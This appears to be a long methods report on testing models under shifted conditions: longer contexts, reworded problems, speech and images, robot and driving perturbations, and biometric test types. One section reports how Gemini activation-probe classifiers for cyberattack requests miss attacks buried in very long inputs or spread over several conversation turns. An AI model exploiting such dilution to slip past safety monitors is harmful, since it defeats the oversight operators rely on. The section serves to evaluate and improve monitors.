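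These results don't isolate the effect of length, because a longer list contains more swaps and so gives the model more work to do as well as more text to read. A tester could separate the two by keeping 20 swaps at the table in question and adding swaps only at other tables. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to solve these tasks with code. An assistant that can run a short program might track the cups easily, so a test for deployment should give the model the tools it will have in use. With 50 examples per task at 512K, a right-or-wrong score near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

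They caught one flaw while designing a related task, in which the model tracks piles of coins. Additions and removals were at first equally likely, so a model could score well by repeating the starting numbers. They varied the odds from pile to pile to prevent this. Every length test should include a naive strategy like this one as a baseline, because otherwise a flat curve may only show that the shortcut works equally well at all lengths.

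Accuracy also falls on questions about documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the 11 models tested at both 32K and 200K tokens lost an average of 23.9 points at the longer length. Accuracy fell most on questions that combine several documents, where Qwen3 Coder dropped from 93% to 61%. The number of documents grew with the context length, so the models also had more to do at 200K.

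*General Decision Models* (2026) groups existing questions by length instead of lengthening them. Jev, a model that can only output decisions from a permitted set, scored 93.5% on questions with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of text and 74.5% on those with around 20,000. This is a found shift, because the two groups contain different questions about different documents. Some of the 19-point drop may have occurred because the longer documents had harder questions.

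### Separating length, distraction and position

Adding text around an answer makes the input longer, and can at the same time introduce material that could mislead the model and move the answer farther from the question or the beginning of the input.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, set out to separate these. They took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, split each into the evidence and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. They also asked the model, in a separate run, to copy out the evidence and the question exactly. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 (8B) copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. It could evidently find the text. (Copying on request doesn't prove that the model used the text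 properly when solving the problem, but it does rule out the simplest explanation.)

They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain nothing to distract a model. In another experiment they blocked the model from processing the filler, and in a third they moved the evidence directly before the question. Performance still fell each time, and they conclude that length alone lowers it.

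Results for the study's commercial models, all from 2024, are less uniform. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on general knowledge, while Gemini gained 6 points on mathematics. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on general knowledge. That drop is so much larger than the others that it may have a separate cause, such as an odd response to a nearly blank message. Claude's published figures for adding up variables and for coding are identical at all four lengths, which looks like a copying error. Length alone can clearly reduce accuracy, but how much depends heavily on the model and the task.

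A tester can measure distraction by keeping the length fixed and changing the filler. *UNREAL* (2026) does this with NoLiMa. The right passage is always present, and the other passages are either random or ones that a search system picked as relevant to the question. The relevant-looking passages harmed performance more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew with the number of passages. Hsieh and colleagues found a similar effect in Yi-34B, whose score fell by about 40 points at 256K when the whole text consisted of competing needles.

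Testing the effect of position requires a third series, in which only the location of the evidence changes. RULER doesn't control position, as Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge. *General Decision Models* groups one set of questions by where the supporting sentence appears, and finds that Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 all did worst when that sentence was near the middle.

| To measure | Change | Keep the same |
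|---|---|---|
| Length | Amount of neutral filler | Evidence directly before the question |
| Distraction | Neutral filler for passages on the same subject | Total length and position |
| Position | Where the evidence lies | Total length and filler |

A limit on answer length can also distort the results, because many current models write out their reasoning before answering and may run out of space. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tests models on counting records in texts of up to 100,000 tokens. At the full length, with one record to find, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 attempts without written reasoning and in 14 of 30 with it. Of the 16 failures with reasoning, 12 hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. Raising the limit may not fix this, because 9 of those 12 answers had begun to repeat themselves. Testers should count cut-off answers separately from wrong ones.

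The same study shows why testing only a few levels can mislead. When Gemma counted 20 records without written reasoning, it was right in 0 of 30 attempts at 5,000 tokens, 21 of 30 at 8,000 and 0 of 30 at 15,000. Chance can't plausibly explain this pattern, and its cause is unknown.

### One question at four lengths

Suppose a haulage company wants to test an assistant that answers questions from the staff handbook. One invented item looks like this:

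- Evidence: "Lorries for Hull leave at 6 p.m. On Fridays they leave two hours earlier."
- Question: "When does the Hull lorry leave on an ordinary Friday?"
- Correct answer: 4 p.m.

The tester places the evidence among handbook pages to make inputs totaling 500, 4,000, 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. Each longer version includes all the pages of the shorter ones, so only the added pages can explain a new failure. The wording of the evidence, question and instructions stays the same, as do the model version, its settings, its tools and the limit on its answer.

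As the context gets longer, the tester can't hold every aspect of the evidence's position constant. If the evidence always lies halfway through, its distance from the question grows from about 250 tokens to 128,000. If it always comes directly before the question, that distance stays fixed but the evidence moves farther from the beginning. It makes sense to run both series.

To make sure that 4 p.m. is still correct at every length, the tester can take four steps:

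1. Search the added pages for "Hull", "Friday" and departure times, and replace any page that gives a competing answer.
2. Look for sentences that change the answer without using those words, such as "From March, all evening departures move forward by an hour". A person or a second model should compare each page separately with the evidence and the question, so that the check doesn't itself depend on handling a long text. A person then decides about every page flagged.
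3. Ask the question with the added pages but without the evidence. The right response is now that the handbook doesn't give the time. If the model often answers "4 p.m.", either the pages give the answer away or the model can guess it.
4. Ask the question with the evidence alone. Failures here have nothing to do with length.

The tester shouldn't use step 4 to delete every item that the model gets wrong once. The baseline would then be 100% by construction, partly because of lucky answers, so the loss at longer lengths would look too large.

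The word "ordinary" in the question also matters. Without it, a page about bank holidays could make two answers defensible.

One item can only succeed or fail at each length, so the tester builds 200 in the same way. The results might be:

| Total length | Evidence halfway through | Evidence directly before the question |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 97% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 96% | 97% |
| 32,000 | 88% | 95% |
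| 256,000 | 70% | 91% |

At 256,000 tokens, the model loses 6 points even when the evidence is next to the question, scoring 91%. It loses another 21 points when the evidence is halfway through the context. The company could recover most of the loss by using a search program to place the relevant page next to the question. If replacing the other handbook pages with neutral filler raised the score from 91% to 94%, distraction by those pages would account for about half of the 6-point loss.

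*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) notes that a planted needle is usually unrelated to the text around it and so easier to find. Using real pages also avoids this problem, because a rule about lorries fits with the rest of this handbook.

### Changing names, numbers and clauses

A tester can also leave the length almost unchanged and vary the wording. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made this approach well known by turning problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into templates. An invented example is "Priya loads 6 crates of 12 parcels and delivers 15 parcels. How many are left?" The template replaces the name and the three numbers with blanks, and the answer is always

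answer = a × b − c

for a crates of b parcels with c delivered. A program fills in the blanks and calculates the new answer. It has to reject values that make no sense, such as more parcels delivered than loaded.

Testers commonly alter a problem in three ways. They can change a name, such as "Priya" to "Tom", which should not affect the answer. They can change the numbers, which gives a new answer by the same method. They can also add an irrelevant clause, such as "Two of the crates are blue", which leaves the answer at 57. Irrelevant clauses are the riskiest to produce automatically, because some may seem relevant. If the clause is "Five of the parcels are damaged", a careful reader may wonder whether the driver leaves those out. Several people should solve a sample of the altered problems without seeing the answer key, and the tester should drop any clause on which they disagree.

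Changing the numbers in a problem can introduce a confound, since a model may do worse because the arithmetic is harder. For example, 47 × 86 − 1,359 is harder to calculate than 6 × 12 − 15. To control for this, the tester can draw the new numbers from the same range as the old ones, or also test the model on the bare calculation.

*GSM-Symbolic* interpreted lower scores on altered problems as a sign that models partly match patterns from training instead of reasoning. Critics replied that many of the drops were no larger than chance would produce. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and averages 87% over 50 altered versions of each. All 5,000 altered problems come from the same 100 originals, and the standard error of the 90% is 3 points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be luck.

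A simple check is to score the original set and each of the 50 altered sets separately, then rank all 51 by score. If all the sets were equally hard, the original would rank first or second only about 4% of the time. Finding the same drop in 20 models is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be, because all 20 were tested on the same 100 originals and probably trained on similar text.

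Even a drop that clearly exceeds chance can have several explanations. The originals may have leaked into the training data, as with the competition problems in the tests across elapsed time. A model that has memorized the answer 57 would still be right if only the name changed, but not if the numbers changed. If changing only the name causes errors, memorized answers are a less likely explanation, and the model may be sensitive to details that shouldn't matter.

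The drops from 2024 don't show how current models would do, and the original problems are now too easy to be very informative. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi k2.5, each solved between 46 and 50 of 50 unaltered GSM8K problems. Detecting small losses from scores this high takes a large test. If a change of wording turns 3% of answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, measuring the 2-point drop to within 1 point takes about 1,500 independent matched pairs. Templates based on harder problems would be more informative.

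### The same question as text, speech and image

According to *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026), models that accept several types of input can answer differently when the same information is given in another form. A matched test presents each question as typed text, a recording and a picture, then compares the three answers to each question.

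When a test changes the type of input, every version of an item has to carry the same information. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) checks this with people. Each item is something recognisable, such as a guitar, and the question asks for a fact about it, such as how many strings it has. For the real recordings, people identified the items 94.5% of the time from video alone, 94.4% from text and 93.1% from sound. The fact is the same in every version, so if a model scores 20 points lower with sound, the small difference in how recognisable the versions are doesn't explain the drop.

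*CSR-Bench* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite each picture and its question as one sentence, then subtracts the score on the sentences from the score on the originals. This is quick to do for thousands of items, but the sentence already names what is in the picture, so the difference mixes failures to recognise the picture with failures to reason about it. The rewriting may also add or drop details, so people should compare a sample of the sentences with the pictures.

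Background noise is a good graded condition for speech, and is usually measured by the *signal-to-noise ratio* in decibels. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 10 it has ten times, and at 0 the two are equal. A tester can mix the same recording of warehouse noise into the same spoken question at each of these levels, which gives matched pairs. As with darkened photographs, the mixing leaves out part of the real effect, because people in a noisy place speak louder and change how they pronounce words. A few questions recorded in real noise would show how much that matters.

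Accents have no such scale, so the result is a list of losses, one for each accent, rather than a degradation curve. Accent is also easy to confound with the speaker's voice, speed and microphone. The tester should record several speakers for each accent, with the same script and equipment, and resample whole speakers when calculating the uncertainty. Two speakers per accent aren't enough, because one unclear speaker could determine the result.

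Many voice systems turn speech into text, then pass the text to a language model. If the first step turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the model's answer can be right for the transcript but wrong for what the speaker said. The tester can measure how much transcription errors lower the score by giving the language model both the system's transcript and a correct one, then comparing the two scores.

A model that processes sound directly has no transcript to inspect, but the tester can ask for one in a separate run. Suppose it answers 920 of 1,000 typed questions correctly and 800 of the same questions spoken in noise. The tester then splits the questions by whether the model transcribed the essential words correctly:

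| Essential words | Questions | Right as text | Right as speech | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed correctly | 850 | 790 | 765 | 25 |
| Transcribed wrongly | 150 | 130 | 35 | 95 |

About four fifths of the loss in this invented example occurs on questions where the model misheard something important. Transcription errors are a confound for a researcher asking whether models reason worse about speech. A company that wants to use a model to answer telephone calls should leave them in, because they are one way noise causes wrong answers. In either case, people should listen to the noisiest recordings and write down the numbers they hear. If they can't tell "fifteen" from "fifty", the correct answer is no longer in the recording.

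### Safety classifiers on long inputs and conversations

Developers of language models also use classifiers to flag harmful requests from users. Building such a classifier from short requests takes the fewest resources, but real users paste in whole codebases and hold long conversations.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most were *activation probes*, small models that use the numbers a language model computes while processing a request. They take very little extra computation because the language model computes those numbers anyway. The team trained the probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations, both harmful and harmless, and included long inputs in the training of only one probe, for comparison. They set each probe's threshold using separate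 short requests and kept it fixed for every test. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code.

A probe with an established design missed about a tenth of the short attacks and almost nine tenths of the long ones. The simplest probe, which averages a score over all tokens, missed nearly every long attack. This can happen because the harmful tokens make up a smaller share of a longer input. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. In a 200-token input, the average is (200 − 150) / 200 = +0.25, so the probe flags it. In a 20,000-token input, the average is −0.99, so the probe misses the attack.

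A probe can use the highest score in the input instead, but then longer harmless inputs are more likely to set off false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of setting one off, independently of the others, a 1,000-token input will do so 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token input 59% of the time. One probe of this type missed none of the long attacks, so it would have ranked first on missed attacks alone, but it flagged about four fifths of the harmless long inputs.

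The team's chosen design takes averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest one. Trained without any long examples, it missed about 3% of long attacks and flagged about 1% of harmless long inputs. Training the established design on long inputs also worked, but required 22 times the training resources.

The selected probe missed about 9% of short attacks, a larger share than it missed of long ones. The difference may not be due to length, because the long attacks contain different harmful requests, which may be easier to recognise. The tests also left out a wide range of lengths between the short and long inputs, so an operator whose users typically send 50,000 tokens can't tell from these results where performance starts to change.

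Multi-turn conversations were harder for the selected probe, which missed about a quarter of the attacks in which the harmful purpose emerged over several turns. It had trained on conversations of this kind, so the misses can't be explained simply by an unfamiliar format. The false alarm rates for conversations are imprecise. They all differ by multiples of about 1.6 points, which suggests that the test had only 61 harmless conversations.

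In a matched version of this test, the tester would place the same harmful and harmless requests in inputs of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 900,000 tokens and report both error rates at each length. For conversations, the tester could spread one request over two, four or eight turns. Experts would have to relabel every version, because the early turns may be harmless by themselves and the classifier should flag the conversation only once a harmful purpose is clear.

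## Robots and vehicles: conditions set before a task and changed during it

Testers of robots and vehicles usually score each attempt as a whole, because an early error changes all the later inputs. An attempt succeeds if the system reaches its goal in the time allowed. A robot arm that reaches two centimetres too far may knock a parcel over, and every picture its camera takes afterwards shows a fallen parcel. The label reader, by contrast, still gets an ordinary photograph of the next parcel after it misreads one.

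Small losses in accuracy can add up over an attempt. Suppose a task takes 50 movements and one bad movement ruins it. A robot that gets each movement right 99% of the time completes about 60% of its attempts. If dim light lowers that rate to 98%, it completes about 36%. Many robots can correct a bad movement with the next one, so the real loss may be much smaller. A tester therefore can't work out the loss for whole attempts from the loss on single pictures.

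An attempt also takes time, so a condition can change while the robot is working. Somebody might move a crate before the arm starts, or while the arm is carrying a parcel towards it. In the second case, the robot has to detect that its earlier observations are out of date.

### LIBERO-Pro2.0

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms, such as putting a book in a caddy. The robot's policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many policies now complete nearly all the original tasks, so researchers have built harder versions.

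*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes the camera, the robot's starting position, the instruction, the light, the background, the image noise or the layout of the scene. Like most earlier suites, it makes these changes before the robot starts. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one policy completed 96.75% of attempts at the original tasks and 80.03% of 10,030 altered ones. LIBERO-Plus also has five levels of difficulty, which *See What Matters* (2026) says are based on how many of four reference models can complete a task. A tester can't use these levels to find out how far a camera may move before a policy fails.

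*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes made during the attempt. Its designers had noticed that policies with high LIBERO scores still made the usual grasping movement when the target object was missing, and moved almost the same way when the instruction was meaningless. They defined 22 changes to make before the attempt, such as moving the target, recoloring it or shifting the camera. They defined another 20 to make during it, such as blocking the arm's path, cutting off a camera or making the robot drop what it is carrying.

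They applied these changes to LIBERO's 40 tasks and got 1,648 valid combinations of a task and a change. They then reviewed every combination in six rounds to check that the robot could still do the altered task. In each round they ran the combination twice and watched the videos, which came to more than 82 hours across the whole review. They corrected or removed combinations that failed the check.

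For the evaluation, they picked eight of the 40 tasks at random, two from each of LIBERO's four groups, and tested 17 policies on them. Here are the success rates for seven of these:

| Policy | No change | Changed beforehand | Changed during the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
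| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

Across all 17 policies, baseline success ranged from 64% to 98%. The policies lost 25 to 42 percentage points when the change was made before the attempt and 17 to 33 when it was made during the attempt. Policies with higher baselines did not always lose less. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 without changes but less often with either kind of change. π0 lost the fewest points to changes made beforehand, mainly because its baseline was low.

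The two lists contain different changes, so the two ranges don't show that changes during an attempt are easier to cope with. One change on the first list, which has no exact counterpart on the second, alters the robot's timing, for example by delaying its movements. With altered timing, 15 of the 17 policies completed 5% of attempts or fewer, but LingBot-VA still completed 87%, so the tasks remained possible. When the instruction was reworded, every policy completed more than 46% of attempts.

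With only eight tasks, a change that makes one task fail every time lowers the overall score by 12.5 points. Most policies seem to have had about 30 attempts per task, judging by the published percentages, but more attempts at the same tasks wouldn't show how a policy does on other tasks. The tested versions may also have been trained on these eight tasks.

The benchmark also does not produce degradation curves, because its designers set the size of each change separately for each task instead of using a common series of levels. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses camera shifts of up to 2, 5 and 10 centimetres, which would allow such curves.

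### The same change, earlier or later

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests seven changes, each made before the attempt in one version and during it in another. LingBot-VA completed 56.7% of attempts when the target container was in a new place from the start, but only 29.2% when the container moved after the robot had picked up the object. With camera changes, it completed only 6.3% of attempts when the change came before the start, but 60.8% when it came during the attempt.

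The container result comes almost entirely from two tasks, in which the robot puts cream cheese or a chocolate pudding into a basket. LingBot-VA fell from 95% to zero on these, while on the other six the timing made little difference on average. π0.5 showed the opposite pattern, scoring about 64% when the container had moved beforehand and 78% when it moved during the attempt. The camera result is much more consistent, as 16 of the 17 policies did better on average across the four groups of tasks when the camera moved during the attempt.

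But the two versions of a change aren't always equally strong. A camera change made before an attempt lasts throughout it, while one made during the attempt may be a brief shake. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of timing with the effect of a different change.

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) created more closely matched pairs by running each simulated attempt twice. The second run repeats the first run's movements exactly until the gripper gets close to an object. Then the scene changes, and the policy has to continue. Over 8,000 such pairs, 14 policies lost 11.0 to 25.7 points.

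The pairs also show that net loss can understate how many successes a model lost. MolmoAct2 completed 6,427 attempts without a change. With the change, it failed 1,336 of these but completed 264 that it had failed without it. Its net loss was 13.4 points, but it lost 20.8% of its original successes. SmolVLA completed only 26% of attempts without a change, so although it had the smallest net loss, 11.0 points, it lost 56% of its successes.

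These pairs measure the total harm, which includes both the difficulty of working in the changed scene and the effect of meeting the change halfway. To separate the two, Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, added a third run. The simulated robot carries out up to five instructions in a row, and all three runs are identical until one chosen instruction begins. In the first run nothing changes. In the second, the change is there when the instruction begins, and in the third, the same change comes while the arm is moving. Calling the success rates Base, Pre and Mid,

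Mid − Base = (Pre − Base) + (Mid − Pre)

If the rates were 80%, 70% and 75%, the changed scene would cost 10 points and meeting it halfway would win back 5.

Ten policies lost between 4.4 and 9.9 points overall. Changes to what the robot sees, such as the camera or the light, reduced performance by 5.4 fewer points if they came while the arm was moving. For changes to the scene or the robot, timing had no detectable effect (estimate −0.6 points, interval −2.2 to +0.9). The camera results in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fit this pattern. LingBot-VA's trouble with the moving basket looks more like a weakness of one policy on two tasks than a general rule.

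The timing of a visual change probably matters because an arm that has almost reached the block depends less on the camera. When Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but left the scene changed, all ten policies did worse than if they had continued without the reset.

The harm could also appear later. Even when a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next instruction with the change than without it. A test that stops at the first success would not detect this effect.

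Pakdamansavoji also included 293 runs in which the change did nothing. In 290 of them, every instruction had the same outcome as before, so random variation between runs can't explain much of the loss. This check takes little effort in any simulated test. A physical robot never repeats its movements exactly, so testing one takes many attempts at each level.

### Whether policies use what they see

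A policy could fail after a change because it ignores the new images, or because the new images confuse it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* investigates this by freezing the camera image just before the change, for an eighth of the steps that a normal attempt takes. It then calculates

feedback gain = (live − frozen, with the change) − (live − frozen, without the change)

where "live" and "frozen" are the success rates with updated and frozen images. For OpenVLA-OFT and a moved target, this is (5.4 − 0.0) − (97.1 − 45.6) = −46.1 points. The average gain was negative for all five policies tested, between −4.1 and −19.8 points.

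A negative gain doesn't mean that a policy ignores new images. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded so rarely after the target moved that live images could add at most 5.4 points. The separate success rates are more informative than the gain. Here are some for π0.5, which completes 93.3% of attempts with live images and no change:

| Change during the attempt | Changed, live images | Changed, frozen images | Not changed, frozen images |
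|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drops the object | 65.3% | 19.4% | 88.1% |
| An obstacle appears in its path | 21.1% | 41.3% | 85.6% |
| The camera moves | 16.3% | 38.8% | 85.6% |

After dropping the object, π0.5 clearly used the new images, since it had to see where the object landed. With the obstacle and the camera shift, it did better when it couldn't see the change for a while. The unfamiliar image may have hurt its performance more than the obstacle itself did.

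A training experiment supports this explanation. The team trained π0.5 further on a mixture of ordinary demonstrations and demonstrations with ten kinds of change. Its success with obstacles rose from 20% to 96%, so most of the loss came from unfamiliarity and not from obstacles making the task impossible. With camera changes, its success rose only from 8% to 21%. The demonstrations with changes came from tasks outside the test, but the ordinary ones covered all 40 LIBERO tasks, including the eight test tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can apply what it learns about obstacles to another task it already knows, but it doesn't show whether the policy can do so on a new task.

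Using new images more often did not reliably help either. Many policies plan several movements at a time and carry them out before using another image. Across five policies and five kinds of change, average success was 21.6% when they carried out the whole plan before using a new image, 24.1% when they carried out half of it, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports that pausing after a change raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of five policies, but this result needs checking. With a pause, π0.5 scored exactly 93.1% for ten different changes. When the target had moved, it scored 93.8% with a pause and 50.4% without one. The paused scores are so close to the baseline that they suggest the change was no longer there, or never took place, in those runs.

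### Several changes at once

For compound shifts, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 20 combinations of two or three changes, which is a small part of a crossed design. The table compares π0.5's results on four of them with the success rate to expect if the two changes acted independently (the product of the separate rates, divided by the 93.3% baseline):

| Combination | First change alone | Second change alone | Expected together | Measured together |
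|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object size, new table texture | 80.8% | 94.2% | 82% | 80.8% |
| Altered opening and position, new object color | 70.0% | 92.5% | 69% | 12.5% |
| Dropped object, reworded instruction | 65.3% | 94.2% | 66% | 17.5% |
| Blocked container, displaced arm | 19.8% | 78.3% | 17% | 73.8% |

The second row is the benchmark's main evidence that a policy that handles single changes may not handle combinations of them. All five policies tested scored at least 69% on each change alone, but between 9% and 13% on the two combined.

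But 12.5% is one task in eight, so every policy would score about this much if the combination had made seven of the eight tasks impossible by mistake. The six rounds of human review covered the 1,648 single changes, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports no such review of the combinations. The last row also suggests that the combinations didn't always contain the same changes as the single tests. π0.5 rarely succeeds when the container is blocked, yet it does well when something also pushes the arm aside. This improvement is improbable, and the other four policies show it too.

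The collapse may still be real, since two changes can make each other worse, as lighting and belt speed can. Checking this would require watching the failed attempts and having a person guide the simulated arm through the combined tasks. Even a few successes would show that the tasks are possible.

### Physical robots

On a real robot, the level of a condition that a tester sets may differ from the level that reaches the policy. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies to put a green ball in a basket with a low-cost arm, then ran each policy ten times in normal light (about 520 lux) and ten times in low light (about 45 lux). The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light.

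This doesn't show that the policies can cope with dark images, because they hardly received any. In low light, the front camera's images were only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19% darker, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. To test the policy itself rather than the whole robot, a tester should lock the exposure at its training setting. Whichever is being tested, the tester should compare the recorded images with the training images. In Cowling's test, the front camera's colors differed more from the training images in normal light than in low light.

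Forty attempts per level are also too few to rule out a moderate loss. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 19. Cowling accidentally ran one policy's low-light series twice. The policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts both times, but the outcomes matched for only 6 of the 10 ball positions, about as many as expected by chance.

Cameras may also explain why two earlier suites disagree about lighting. Cowling notes that Factor World found lighting to be one of the easier changes for a real robot, while THE COLOSSEUM ranked it among the most harmful in simulation. A simulator can darken the image directly, whereas a real camera compensates. This can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated policies in *RoboLab* (2026) still succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts when the light's intensity varied by a factor of 500. Those policies were much more sensitive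 to the position of the wrist camera.

Other changes in lighting can do more harm than dimming. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested a real arm under six unfamiliar kinds of light. A policy with ordinary training did much worse in everyday lighting than under the original white light, except when the light was merely dim. *RoboLight* (2026) varied the color, direction and intensity of the light and found that most failures began with a misjudged position. The gripper closed without securing the object, and the robot then went through the stacking motion without it. Each change was tested with only 20 attempts per task, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

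Researchers can make many of the simulated changes on a real table. In *RoboSnap* (2026), testers moved the object by 10 centimetres, added clutter, switched off the room light, laid a tablecloth, moved the camera or started the arm from another position. They made one change at a time, always before the attempt. Staging such changes halfway through an attempt is harder, because someone has to move the object or the camera at the same point each time.

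### Driver assistance

A component of a car's software, such as the one that finds the road in an image, can fail without the car leaving the road. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, measured both component failures and failures of the car to stay on the road. They collected from earlier research 38 ways of altering an image and kept 32. To set levels of intensity for each alteration, they increased it until they could no longer understand the scene, then divided the range below that point into five equal steps.

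The component test used SegFormer, which labels each pixel of a road scene and is scored from 0 to 1 by the overlap between the predicted and true areas. The vehicle test used DAVE-2, which turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each of the five levels in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. It completed every road in both simulators when nothing was altered.

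| Alteration, averaged over five levels | SegFormer's overlap | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 60% | 94% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colors | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

Impulse noise was one of the two worst alterations for SegFormer but hardly affected the driving. Sharpening had no visible effect on SegFormer's average score, but it made the car fail on 40% of the roads in Udacity.

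SegFormer isn't part of DAVE-2, so comparing the two doesn't show that a component's errors are harmless to the vehicle. The models were trained differently, and DAVE-2 may simply be less sensitive to noise. To see how errors carry over, a tester could measure DAVE-2's steering errors on altered stored pictures, then let it drive with the same alterations. If it made large errors on the pictures but failed few drives, the car would be correcting its mistakes along the way.

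The kind of failure also matters. When the images had too much color, the Donkey Car failed 27 of 50 drives, all because it ran out of time. A test that counted only departures from the road would have recorded no failures. With one kind of noise, the Udacity car completed 86% of the roads but swerved far more than usual.

Altering each image took time, and the delay is a second change in conditions for a moving car. One type of blur took 96 milliseconds per image, but the faster simulator shows a new image every 33 milliseconds. Lambertenghi and colleagues left that blur out because the delay alone could have caused a crash.

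The two simulators often disagreed. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the likely reason is that the simulators model the car's movement differently, but the team also trained DAVE-2 separately for each one. Testing a second copy of the model in each simulator, trained from a different random start, would show how much of the disagreement comes from training. The study didn't test how well either simulator predicts what happens on a real road.

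Lambertenghi and colleagues trained DAVE-2 further on altered images and tested it in Udacity's simulated weather. The share of roads it completed in rain rose from 42% to 78%. The share also rose in clear weather, from 64% to 78% (these roads were harder than the first ten), so some of the gain in rain may come from practice on extra roads rather than from the altered images. The largest reported gain was in the dark, from 5% to 85%, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The other success rates fit a total of 14 roads, and the paper reports seven failures in the dark before the extra training.

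## From stored data to real use: the biometric experience

A driving model that copes with simulated rain may still fail on a wet road. Biometric testers met this kind of gap early, and they have names for the steps between stored data and real use. Phillips, Martin and colleagues (2000), in *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems*, distinguish three kinds of test:

- A *technology test* runs software on stored samples that its developers haven't seen. FERET was a test of this kind.
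- A *scenario test* puts a complete system, with its own camera or other sensor, in front of people in a rehearsed setting. The setting represents a class of uses, such as entry to a secure room.
- An *operational test* measures one particular system in one particular place, such as product X at the entrance to building Y.

The international standards for biometric testing, the ISO/IEC 19795 series, use the same terms. Part 1 gives general principles, Part 2 covers technology and scenario tests, and Part 6 covers operational tests. According to the National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010), the standards are meant to prevent biased data collection and analysis, improve estimates of performance in the field, and clarify how far a result applies. A test that follows the standards is well documented, but its error rates may still not hold in another building.

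### One gate, three tests

Suppose the parcel company wants a face recognition gate at its staff entrance. Employees tap a card and look at a camera, and the gate opens if the picture matches the one on file. (The gate and its figures are invented.)

For the technology test, the company runs the gate's software on 20,000 stored pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person. The software rejects 1% of the pairs at a threshold that accepts 1 false identity claim in 10,000. The company can repeat this test exactly, darken the photographs in steps, and test rival programs on the same photographs. However, the photographs were not taken by the gate's own camera, and the people in them were not hurrying to work.

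For the scenario test, the company sets up the gate in an empty hall and sends 200 volunteers through it under bright and dim lamps. The gate turns away 4% of them. This figure reflects the camera, its height, the on-screen instructions and how people respond to them. The company still controls the lamps and knows who everybody is, but it can no longer repeat the test exactly. If it compares two rival gates, they can't photograph a volunteer at the same moment, and someone who has practised on one may stand better at the next. Phillips, Martin and colleagues advise testing the systems as close together in time as possible, with several attempts per person. Varying the order of the gates also helps.

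In the operational test, the gate runs at the real entrance for three months and turns away employees on 7% of their attempts. The conditions now include low morning sun, wet glasses and people carrying boxes, which the company no longer controls. The company also can't observe every mistake. Employees will complain if the gate wrongly rejects them, but nobody will report getting in on a colleague's card, so the company has to send in volunteers with borrowed cards to measure false acceptances.

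### The argument against carrying error rates over

Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield (2010) argue in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing* that the three kinds of test measure different quantities, so it is not surprising when their results disagree. If they are right, 1%, 4% and 7% are not three points on a degradation curve.

In the philosophy of science, Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine argued that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with the equipment, the conditions and the background assumptions, never in isolation. The gate's 4% result therefore depends on the software, the lamps, the volunteers and their attitudes.

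The tester therefore has to know, control and report whatever affects the result. Anything the tester can't control becomes part of the uncertainty. Wayman and colleagues take this requirement from Churchill Eisenhart, a statistician at NIST's predecessor, who held that a procedure without such control doesn't measure anything.

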